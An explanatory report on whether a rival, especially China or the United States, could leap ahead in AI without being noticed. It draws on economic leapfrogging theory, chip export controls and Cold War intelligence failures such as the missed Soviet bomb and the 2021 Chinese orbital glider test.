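# Could a rival power leap ahead in AI unnoticed? Theory, history, indicators and assessments of the United States and China

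## What it means for a rival to leap ahead unnoticed

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government wants to know how advanced the other's AI is. Some of this is public, because companies in both countries sell AI systems, publish research and advertise their test scores, and armies parade their drones. Outsiders have to infer the rest from indirect signs such as chip shipments, patents and procurement notices. A government may wrongly infer that its rival has made a breakthrough, or it may go on believing itself ahead after it has fallen behind.

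*Leapfrogging* means overtaking a leader by moving to a newer or different technology rather than catching up along the same path. *Technological surprise* occurs when a rival shows a capability that the observer had not expected, had expected later, or had not thought important. Either can happen without the other, since a follower can leapfrog in public view and a secret programme can greatly surprise observers with familiar methods.

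### Frontier models, and why states want them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. "General" means that the same model can draft a contract, debug a program and answer a chemistry question, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Nearly all frontier models come from deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains. Engineers set up layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They then use a training procedure to find the right strengths, instead of writing rules for the model to follow. These strengths are called weights, and they are a kind of parameter.

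The first stage of training a language model, called pre-training, works roughly like this. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the error smaller. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, gives figures for Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba: a trillion parameters, 36 trillion tokens of data and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 33 times as many.

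Developers then train the model further on narrower material, so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems or uses software tools. They can also use more computing power when the model runs, which lets it work through intermediate steps before it answers. Until about 2025, most improvement came from making models bigger. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share has come from these later stages.

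Computing power, or compute, depends on how many chips a developer has, how good they are and how long they run. Most are graphics processing units, originally designed for video games but also suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. A big training run uses thousands of them for so long that some break down before it ends. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers accept the expense because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that performance improves predictably as parameters, data and training compute grow.

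Outsiders can track some of these ingredients much more easily than others. Chips are the easiest because someone has to make, ship and power them. Data is harder to track, and a better training method may leave no trace, since it is an idea that companies have every reason to guard as a trade secret. How much outsiders can learn also depends on how a developer releases its models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but outsiders can test a closed model only through the developer's interface, and they cannot test an unreleased model in either way.

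States want these systems because they expect a general technology to bring general advantages. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Donald Trump wrote that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could reshape the global balance of power and create entirely new industries. China's cabinet, the State Council, gave similar reasons in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it describes AI as a "strategic technology", a new engine of economic growth and a means to strengthen national defence. One skill with military uses is finding software vulnerabilities. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and the same skill serves equally well to repair a network or to break into one.

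### Catching up, overtaking, leapfrogging and better use

People who talk of a rival "closing in" or "pulling ahead" tend to confuse four different events. Suppose one country, Norland, has the best AI and its rival, Estmark, does not.

In January, Norland's best model can do a day of an accountant's work unaided. Estmark's best model can do the same in October, using the same kind of network and training. A year later, Estmark needs only three months to match Norland's newest model. Estmark is catching up on the same path. Its lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it, has fallen from nine months to three, but Norland is still ahead. A shrinking lag need not reach zero, because some ways of catching up work only while there is somebody to copy. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger,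 model. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent (Chan 2026).

Suppose instead that Estmark builds power stations and chip factories faster than Norland does, and trains a familiar kind of model with three times the compute. Its model beats Norland's on the tests that both countries already use. Estmark has overtaken Norland on the same path, without any new ideas.

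Leapfrogging, by contrast, would mean taking a different technical route. Suppose a group of Estmark's scientists gives up on text and builds a system that learns by handling objects in workshops. They design their own network, which needs a hundredth of the chips. Within a few years the system can do most of what Norland's models do and much that they cannot, and Norland's enormous stock of chips is an advantage only for the older approach.

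Or the two countries may have equally good models, perhaps the same one, because Norland's companies published the weights. Estmark puts its model to work in every port, hospital and artillery unit within a year, while Norland's ministries are still arguing over the contract. Estmark is ahead only in using AI, so comparing the two countries' models would not reveal its lead.

People who write about China have all of these events in mind but don't always separate them. Chan describes Chinese industry and policymakers as running "several different AI races", above all in model efficiency, adoption, and bringing AI into the physical world. Luong sees a distinct theory, in which a country wins AI leadership through very wide adoption and constant revision instead of a single breakthrough model. The argument relies on embodied AI, which learns and acts through robots, vehicles or sensors. Cheap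 open models go into factories, the factories generate data that nobody else has, and the data improve the next models. If that loop works as described, better use today could become a technical lead later, even while American models keep scoring higher on standard tests. Luong writes only that the advantages "may" compound, which seems appropriately cautious, since nobody has yet seen the long-run result.

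### Hidden, unmeasured or misjudged

Whether a leap goes unnoticed depends on who is looking. A chip engineer in Norland may know something about Estmark that never reaches Norland's intelligence service, and the service may know things it keeps from the public. But any one observer can miss a capability in three ways.

It may be hidden. Estmark's army trains a model in a data centre inside a mountain and tells no one.

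A capability may be visible while nobody measures it. Estmark's universities publish full details and films of a robot that learns a new trade in an afternoon. Norland's analysts rank countries by their scores in mathematics and coding, so the robot appears in none of their tables. Here, as in the case of the mountain, Estmark has an untracked capability, meaning one that the observer's routine measurements would not register.

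Or the observer may measure it but misjudge its importance. Norland's testers find that a new Estmark model writes poor essays but plans freight routes better than anything they have seen. They record the result correctly but rank the model eleventh overall. Two years later, Estmark can supply an army with half the lorries that Norland's generals had thought necessary.

These failures to notice need different remedies. More spies might find the mountain, but they would not help the analysts who already had the freight result in a spreadsheet. A new test would reveal the robot, but someone would still have to decide whether it mattered.

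Some combinations are also more plausible than others. A rival that overtakes on the same path makes progress that existing tests detect, so it would have to hide its model. Better use of AI is nearly impossible to hide because it happens in thousands of workplaces at once. Observers miss it because they do not measure it, or because they measure it and dismiss it as unimportant. Leapfrogging can go unnoticed in any of these ways, and a method from an unfashionable field might go unnoticed in each of them in turn.

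A hidden lead is also hard to assess because silence is consistent with both a well-kept secret and no secret at all. An observer therefore needs indicators, which are signs whose presence or absence should change the estimate. For example, a large secret training run would still need chips and electricity, so an observer who searches well for those and finds none has some evidence against such a run. The same search could miss a small run based on a new idea, which might need very little of either.

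### The United States, China and the chip controls

In the United States, private companies build the frontier models. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and Meta and SpaceXAI also compete. Most keep their best models closed, and they rely on very large amounts of compute. Chan puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. The government's stated aim, in Trump's July 2025 foreword to its AI Action Plan, is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House argues in the plan's opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain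 the economic and military benefits.

China's main developers include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Most of them publish their weights and charge little, and in April 2026 Chan judged their best models to be several months or more behind the American ones. The state's ambitions predate all of these models. In the 2017 plan, the State Council aimed for China's AI to keep pace with the advanced world level by 2020, for some of its technologies to lead the world by 2025, and for the country to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also wrote that the country had an initial capability for "leapfrog development" in such areas as autonomous learning and swarm intelligence.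 The fields where it wanted breakthroughs by 2030 included brain-inspired AI, whose design borrows from the structure or workings of the brain. The plan uses "leapfrog" loosely, at times to mean little more than rapid progress.

AI Plus, the newer programme, is mostly about putting AI to use. It is based on the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also promises support for "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures, so it is still interested in other routes. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial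 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, although DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of it. As Luong concedes, it is an open question whether China chose this course freely or settled on it because it had fewer chips.

The shortage of chips is partly a result of American policy. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS issued the first broad set against China in October 2022. It tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with the stated aim of restricting China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its armed forces.

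Officials reviewing an application either apply a "presumption of denial", refusing it unless there is a strong reason not to, or judge it case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. An American laboratory must test the chips, sales may not delay orders from American customers, and an exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. BIS said it wanted to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. In November 2026 it addressed a gap in the controls, the remote rental of chips, with a new rule that it describes as a way to stop companies from getting round the controls through data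 centres in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that exporters would also need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a raised risk that buyers would pass chips on.

Each state fears that the other will leap ahead. *China closes the technology gap with the US* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from September, quotes the scholar Samm Sacks calling the American lead "narrow and fragile" and reports that US officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. It also covers an article by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Two months later, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen.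 They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They still disagreed about chips and export controls, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What each kind of evidence observes

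Anyone checking for an unnoticed lead has to use very different kinds of evidence. Economic theory describes the conditions under which leaders lose, but provides no direct observations. In historical cases, once the archives open, researchers can compare what an observer believed with what the rival actually had. Tests of released models measure how those models perform on a chosen set of questions. Forecasts and intelligence estimates record what informed people expected, which can later be compared with events. Chip counts measure inputs, but show little about how well a developer uses them. Research papers and patents show what scientists chose to make public, and state plans show what officials intend to fund. Military records cover purchases, exercises and equipment on display. Evidence about models still inside a laboratory comes mainly from company disclosures, along with leaks and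 the occasional accident.

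## Theories of how followers overtake leaders

In 1700 the Netherlands produced $440 per head, against Britain's $288 (at 1970 American prices). By 1820 Britain was ahead, and by 1950 the United States was well ahead of Britain. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) treats these reversals as a puzzle, because people get better at what they practise, so a leading country should keep pulling away, as leaders do for long stretches. The paper explains the reversals with a mathematical model in which a leader's own success gives it good reason to pass up a better technology.

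### How experience can hold a leader back

The model has two countries with equal workforces, again called Norland (the leader) and Estmark (the follower). Both make food and manufactures. One worker always makes one unit of food in either country, but manufacturing improves with practice. A country's output of manufactures is Q = A(K) × L, where L is the number of workers making them and A is output per worker. A rises with K, the total the country has made so far by the method in use, but by less and less as the method matures.

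Brezis and colleagues assume that know-how passes between people who meet. Every firm in Norland therefore learns from the experience of every other firm, but none of this know-how reaches other countries.

Wages in the two countries depend on how people divide their spending between manufactures and food. Suppose they spend a share μ of their income on manufactures, and that μ is more than half. If Norland makes all the manufactures and Estmark all the food, Norland's workers receive μ of the world's spending and Estmark's receive 1 − μ. The workforces are equal in size, so Norland's wage is μ/(1 − μ) times Estmark's. If μ is about 77%, Norland's workers earn 10 for every 3 that Estmark's earn.

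Until somebody invents something new, Norland's lead only grows. Its factories gain experience, while Estmark has no factories and gains none. Then a new method appears. A beginner in either country can make 4 units with it, against the 10 that an experienced Norland worker makes with the old one. Suppose Estmark's workers, who have hardly used the old method, could make only 2 units with it. The cost of a unit is the wage divided by output per worker:

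| | Old method | New method, at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Norland (wage 10) | 10 units per worker, cost 1.00 | 4 units per worker, cost 2.50 |
| Estmark (wage 3) | 2 units per worker, cost 1.50 | 4 units per worker, cost 0.75 |

Norland's firms don't use the new method because it would raise their costs by 150%. Estmark's firms adopt it because it lets them undercut Norland. Demand for their workers immediately raises Estmark's wage from 3 to 4, and both countries then make manufactures at a cost of 1. After that, Estmark learns quickly because it is at the steep beginning of the new method's learning curve. Its workers make 5 units each, then 8, and their wages rise in step. Norland is near the flat top of the old curve and stays at about 10 units per worker. When Estmark passes 10, the pattern of trade reverses, with Estmark giving up food production altogether and Norland having to start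 it.

This can happen even if Norland's firms are far-sighted. Suppose one of them knows that the new method will prove better in the end. If it switches now, it pays 2.5 to make what its neighbours make for 1, and they get whatever it learns for free. Even if it expects all the others to switch tomorrow, it does better to keep the old method until they have learned the new one, and then switch. Every firm reasons the same way, so none switches. Brezis and colleagues point out that a well-informed government could break the deadlock by giving firms an incentive to switch.

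They list four conditions for a reversal, each of which corresponds to something in the model:

1. The wage gap between leader and challenger must be large. The new method's starting productivity, divided by the leader's current productivity, has to exceed the follower's wage divided by the leader's: A₂(0)/A₁ > (1 − μ)/μ. In the example, 0.4 exceeds 0.3. If Estmark's wage were 5, its cost would be 1.25 and it would not adopt either.
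2. The new method must look unproductive to experienced producers, or A₂(0) < A₁. Here 4 is less than 10.
3. Experience with the old method must not help much with the new one. The model has it not helping at all, so that everyone starts from zero.
4. The new method must eventually be much more productive than the old.

Given the inequalities for wages and starting productivity, and Estmark's wage of 3, the follower moves alone only if the new method starts between 3 and 10 units. A method that starts below 3 attracts neither country, and one that starts above 10 attracts both at once. Two assumptions not on the list also matter a great deal. The follower has to learn fast enough to catch a leader that is still improving a little. Firms must also share what they learn with their compatriots but not with foreigners. Otherwise, a far-sighted Norland firm could profit from starting early by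 keeping what it learns to itself, or all of Norland could pick up the method from Estmark.

The paper illustrates this with historical examples but does not test it statistically. The Dutch, who paid higher wages than the English and already led in shipping, banking and trade, saw little appeal in cotton spinning. Brezis and colleagues also thought in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but this did not happen.

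If the model is right, a leap takes a long time to prepare and happens in public. Estmark sells its goods from the first day, and Norland's experts examine the new method and correctly judge it to be worse. Their only mistake is to assume that its initial performance shows how good it will become. The overtaking itself can still be abrupt. An analyst would have years of warning from comparing rates of improvement, but would be reassured until quite late if they compared only levels of performance.

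### Whether the model fits AI

In the model, a leader stays on the old path because no firm can afford to leave it. This seems unlikely to be true of the leading AI companies. By Chan's count, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. About a thousandth of that would cover the cost of building a leading system. A company of that size could pay for a serious attempt at a second approach without giving up the first, and could keep much of what it learned to itself.

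Brezis and colleagues summarise other economists' mixed results on firms that can keep their discoveries. Gilbert and Newbery showed that a monopolist will make an invention before any rival does if it is certain how the invention will turn out. Reinganum showed that under uncertainty the monopolist may try less hard than a challenger, because success would partly replace profits it already earns. Reinganum's case seems closer to that of AI, because nobody knows which new approach will work. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, so a company that shelves a promising idea to protect its profits may lose them to one of the others.

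Paying for research may also not be enough, because a country in the model learns by producing, and a research group produces very little. If people master a new kind of AI through laboratory experiments, a well-funded team in the leading country can probably keep up. But if they master it by running robots in thousands of factories, as in the loop Luong describes, the leader would have to install robots on the same scale while they were still worse than the alternative, which Norland's firms decline to do.

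China's shortage of chips, like Estmark's low wages, pushes a follower towards something new, but it does so by making an input more expensive, whereas low wages make one cheaper. Suppose the familiar way to reach some level of capability takes 100 units of compute and 10 of researchers' time, and a new way takes 20 and 110. A leader with plenty of chips might pay 1 per unit for both inputs. The familiar way would then cost it 110 and the new way 130, so it would keep the familiar way. For a follower that pays 3 per unit of compute, the familiar way costs 310 and the new way 170. The follower switches, as Estmark did, but its costs are still well above the leader's 110. Estmark could cover its costs from sales while it learned. A follower short of chips needs a protected market or a government willing to fund it in the meantime, and China's State Council has at least promised support for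 new model architectures.

For some kinds of AI, actual low wages might matter more than chips. If robots learn best from people demonstrating a job, the thousands of hours of demonstration will cost less where labour is cheap. That would fit the model much more closely.

Whether experience carries over is just as uncertain. The Takshashila Institution, in *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), wrote that DeepSeek's open models rival Western ones on benchmarks for a fraction of the cost and energy. A shortage of chips would encourage such efficiency. But DeepSeek makes conventional language models, so American engineers can understand its savings and apply them to a much larger stock of chips. A saving that the leader can adopt within months does not let a follower overtake it. The theoretical model would apply to a method so different that skill with today's networks was little use,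 and it would fail if American laboratories learned such a method as quickly as their Chinese rivals, or faster because of what they already knew.

### Copying as an advantage, and why it may have shrunk

A follower may not need a new technology if it can save effort by copying. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantage of backwardness". *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how international relations scholars use the idea. They argue that an imitator avoids the cost of the original research and the innovator's mistakes, including projects that turn out to be impossible. It can then spend the savings on improving the design and perhaps beat the original. In 1905 Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships. By 1913, after buying foreign ships, learning from them and improving on them, Japan had commissioned two battleships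 that surpassed their British counterparts in speed and tonnage.

Copying helps less as a follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Furukawa (2014), in *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition*, reached a similar result in a model where knowledge leaks between two countries. If innovation is so unprofitable that only the leader does it, the follower can at best catch up. If it is profitable enough for both to innovate, the follower can use its own discoveries as well as the leader's, and may overtake the leader. If knowledge also crosses borders easily enough, the lead can alternate indefinitely, without the kind of outside shock that the model by Brezis and colleagues requires. Chan's point about the limits of distillation fits the case where the follower only copies.

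If this theory is right, overtaking should follow a period of near-equality, and people who track the lag should see it coming. The theory would not easily explain an advance in a field where the leader had done nothing, since the follower would have had nothing to copy. A follower that had free access to the leader's work but stayed equally far behind for many years would also be evidence against it.

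Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons were easy to imitate in the early twentieth century but have since become very hard to imitate because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with others, and small errors can be ruinous. For example, three screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch from the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

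Complexity hinders a copier in two ways. First, the copier needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning its own laboratories, machines and skilled people, before it can use a foreign design. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Second, much of the designers' knowledge is tacit, meaning that it comes from experience and was never written down. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge when its experts leave. The United States used a certain material in its nuclear warheads in the 1980s, but when it later needed more, most of the experts had left and few records survived. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

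To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compared two followers, Germany and China. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every existing one obsolete. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had been building warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new type since 1903 and worked on obsolete designs until late 1905. Germany still matched the ship within three to five years, and its gunnery at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 was almost as accurate as Britain's, with about 2.3% of shots hitting against 2.45%. China was much better placed to copy the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its military spending rose roughly tenfold between 1991 and 2017, and it had access to foreign partners and stolen data on a scale Germany never had. Twenty years after China began its effort, Gilli and Gilli still judged its stealth fighter inferior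 to the F-22.

Gilli and Gilli's two cases can't establish a trend over a century, and one of them, the stealth fighter, is about as hard to copy as any they could have chosen. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states simply buy advanced technology. It also argues, and this seems right, that governments impose export controls because the technical obstacles to copying are not high enough on their own.

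AI fits the argument only in part. Making advanced chips looks like the propeller case, since a stolen design is useless without machines precise enough to carry it out. A trained model, however, is a file, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it without knowing why its makers built it as they did. A thief would still need the makers' tacit knowledge to build the next one. But Chinese developers have repeatedly built good models of their own. If training a frontier model were as hard to imitate as building a stealth fighter, they should be many years behind, rather than the several months or more that Chan estimated.

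Gilli and Gilli would not expect a sudden leap by imitation in any highly complex technology. By the same argument, if a rival did get ahead by its own route, and its lead depended on the know-how of several thousand engineers, the former leader would have the same trouble copying it.

### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks scholars pay too much attention to who invents what. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most effectively. Such a technology keeps improving, works well alongside other inventions and has uses almost everywhere. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he gives electricity as an example, because nearly every sector could adopt it.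 The older view, which he calls the leading-sector approach, is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, discusses his three historical cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain's many mechanical and civil engineers, and the many workers who learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, brought machinery and the factory system into one trade after another. In the Second Industrial Revolution, the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, even though Germany had the most celebrated chemists.

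The third case is Japan's challenge to the United States, which Brezis and colleagues had wondered about. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and on the leading-sector view Japan should have overtaken the United States. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. In all three cases, Ding mainly credits what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, courses and training schemes that produce large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

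In this theory, decades may pass between an invention and its effect on productivity, so the important shift happens long before it appears in the national accounts. Drezner cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A rival could likewise gain ground unnoticed, without hiding anything, while analysts compared patents and prize-winning laboratories.

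Ding applied the theory to AI and concluded that the United States was better placed than China, because software skills were more widespread there and businesses adopted digital technology more readily. China's AI Plus programme aims for 90% adoption by 2030. If China reaches that target and productivity rises across its economy, Ding will have been right that adoption matters but wrong about which country was better placed. The theory itself would be in doubt if a country took the economic lead within a few years of a breakthrough, or if a country that invented a great deal but spread the results poorly still pulled ahead.

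Drezner mainly objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Ding replied that there are some early signs, such as how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Wei and Solingen would like him to specify beforehand which institutions spread technology well, instead of inferring it from who succeeded.

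Kang objects that Japan may have failed simply because it was too small. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the total size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per head. Ding answers that power depends on size and efficiency together. By that standard, Japan came closer than China has. In the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, with about 85% of the output per head, while China's economy in 2025 was around 65% of the size of America's.

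Also in the reviews, Seow asks how a state knows that a technology has spread, and by whose measure, since systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy and oversold. A target of 90% adoption raises this doubt because officials may count programs that nobody uses. Wei and Solingen suggest that AI may differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so fast that it becomes the main force behind its own spread. Businesses needed electricians to adopt electricity, but if AI agents can do much of the work of fitting AI into a business, a country might need fewer trained people to adopt it. The decades-long delay on which Ding's theory rests could then shrink to a few years, and a rival that overtook the leader by using AI better would give much less warning than his three cases suggest.

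### What adoption costs an army

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argues in his adoption-capacity theory that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive, but a state could build up a programme gradually without remaking its whole army, so they went to countries that could pay and widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. An innovation that costs little but upsets established careers and habits narrows that gap. Newcomers adopt it easily because they have less to undo, while the leading power may own the same equipment and get little from it.

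The second combination allows the fastest reversals of any theory here, because the follower only has to reorganise before the leader does. It does not have to invent anything or wait for a whole economy to change.

It is not obvious whether money or organisation is the bigger obstacle to adopting AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compared AI to enabling technologies such as the combustion engine or electricity rather than to a particular weapon, so the costs of adopting it depend on the use. Training a frontier model is very expensive, which favours rich leaders. Running somebody else's open-weight model is much cheaper, and the obstacle is more likely to be organisational. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worried that American companies would lead in breakthroughs while the American government fell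 behind in using them, held back by old bureaucracies, its budget process and its relations with Congress. He thought China might get the technology later but adopt it faster.

The theory would be much weaker if two armies bought similar AI, only one of them reorganised around it, and both gained equally. Checking this requires measuring how ready an organisation is to change, which has proved difficult. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Gilli and Gilli disputed Horowitz's account of which groups adopted suicide bombing, and the two sides could not agree on whether an organisation's size was a fair test of the theory. Analysts who want to know whether the American or the Chinese armed forces will adapt sooner face the same problem, and they need to solve it before a war breaks out.

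## Historical surprises and false alarms

Most of the usable evidence on how well governments notice what a rival is building comes from the United States during the Cold War, because the US government has declassified many of its intelligence estimates from that period.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes their forecasts over the next three years as becoming more precise but less accurate. By July 1948, they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and called mid-1950 "remotely possible" (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive).

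The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters. According to Burr (2009), this was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes. The system had been in routine operation only since that spring. On 20 September, while scientists were already studying the debris, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later. The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", but even the earliest date in the estimates was about ten months too late.

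The analysts had had good evidence for more than two years. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. Within weeks the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed three wagonloads going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German team was producing uranium. Analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

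They didn't believe it, because they thought they knew how much uranium the Soviet Union had. Prewar geological surveys had found no rich deposits there, and the Americans and British had bought up the best ore elsewhere. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors, but that known Soviet reserves could not supply a project of that size, so the programme must be going badly. Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals. A 1949 estimate published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, mentions signs of a finished plutonium extraction plant. The estimate took these signs into account in its earliest date, but suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract.

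Analysts also assumed that Western export controls were holding the Soviet programme back, and they based their timetable on the American wartime project. But the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had German specialists and stolen American secrets. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two, whereas the CIA's analysts thought it had not helped at all. Another problem, Steury notes, was that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was specifically about the Soviet bomb.

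### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Western governments suspected it of cheating but did not know on what scale. According to The Spectator (1993), the CIA blamed weapons research when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Kremlin denied it, but Russia's president eventually admitted the truth.

According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories disguised as civilian, many of them in a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* that the stockpiles included hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. These figures are one participant's account, but other former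 insiders have also described a very large programme.

Apart from the outbreak, outsiders could see little. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon, and the treaty did not provide for inspections. The West learned the programme's real scope only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Even then few people knew. Britain quietly told the United States, and President Bush did not raise the matter when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that December, according to the National Security Archive. The British press first named Pasechnik in 1993.

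Defectors could not answer every question either, because even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the Soviet leadership had decided on the programme. The West therefore learned a lot about the programme's laboratories but less about the leadership's intentions.

### China's orbital glider

Axios' *New details emerge on Beijing's hypersonic weapons test last summer* (2021) reported that China's July 2021 test caught American intelligence by surprise. No declassified estimate shows what American intelligence had expected of China's orbital weapons before then. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, told reporters in October that he was "not surprised", but he was speaking about China's military news in general, nearly three months after the test.

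On 27 July China launched a rocket that carried a hypersonic glider, an unpowered craft that can manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. General John Hyten, the second most senior American officer, told CBS News that the rocket went around the world and released the glider, which flew back to China and landed "close enough" to its target (*No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons*). The flight covered about 40,000 kilometres and lasted more than 100 minutes, according to the Pentagon's 2022 report on China, as summarised in *The Pentagon's 2022 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2022). Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, while American early-warning radars mostly face north.

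China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. In *China's Tests Are No Sputnik Moment*, Acton (2021) suspected a weapon but could not rule out a spaceplane, because the two can look the same in flight. The Pentagon later described the test as a weapons launch.

Public signs had preceded China's missile test. *De-hyping China's Missile Test* (Tracy, 2021) lists a shorter-range glider that China had paraded in 2019 and Chinese engineering papers on orbital bombardment. The Soviet Union had deployed an orbital weapon in the 1960s, and the United States had worked on hypersonic craft in the same decade. Tracy also cites a speech in which the US Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, spoke of possible Chinese "strikes from space". But Kendall gave the speech in September 2021, after the test, so it does not show that anyone expected the test. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos,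 2021) reported that Kendall later said he had only been describing what was feasible.

Tracy concludes that China's glider test combined two old technologies and should have surprised nobody. Richard told the Senate in 2022 that no nation had ever demonstrated such a capability (The Washington Times, 2022). These views are compatible, since someone who knew about both technologies could still be surprised to see them work together. Acton's argument that the test mattered little seems stronger. China had been able to hit the United States with nuclear missiles since the 1980s, and American defences were built to stop only North Korea's. The glider would matter much more if the United States built defences that could stop China's ordinary missiles.

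### China's unlisted supercomputers

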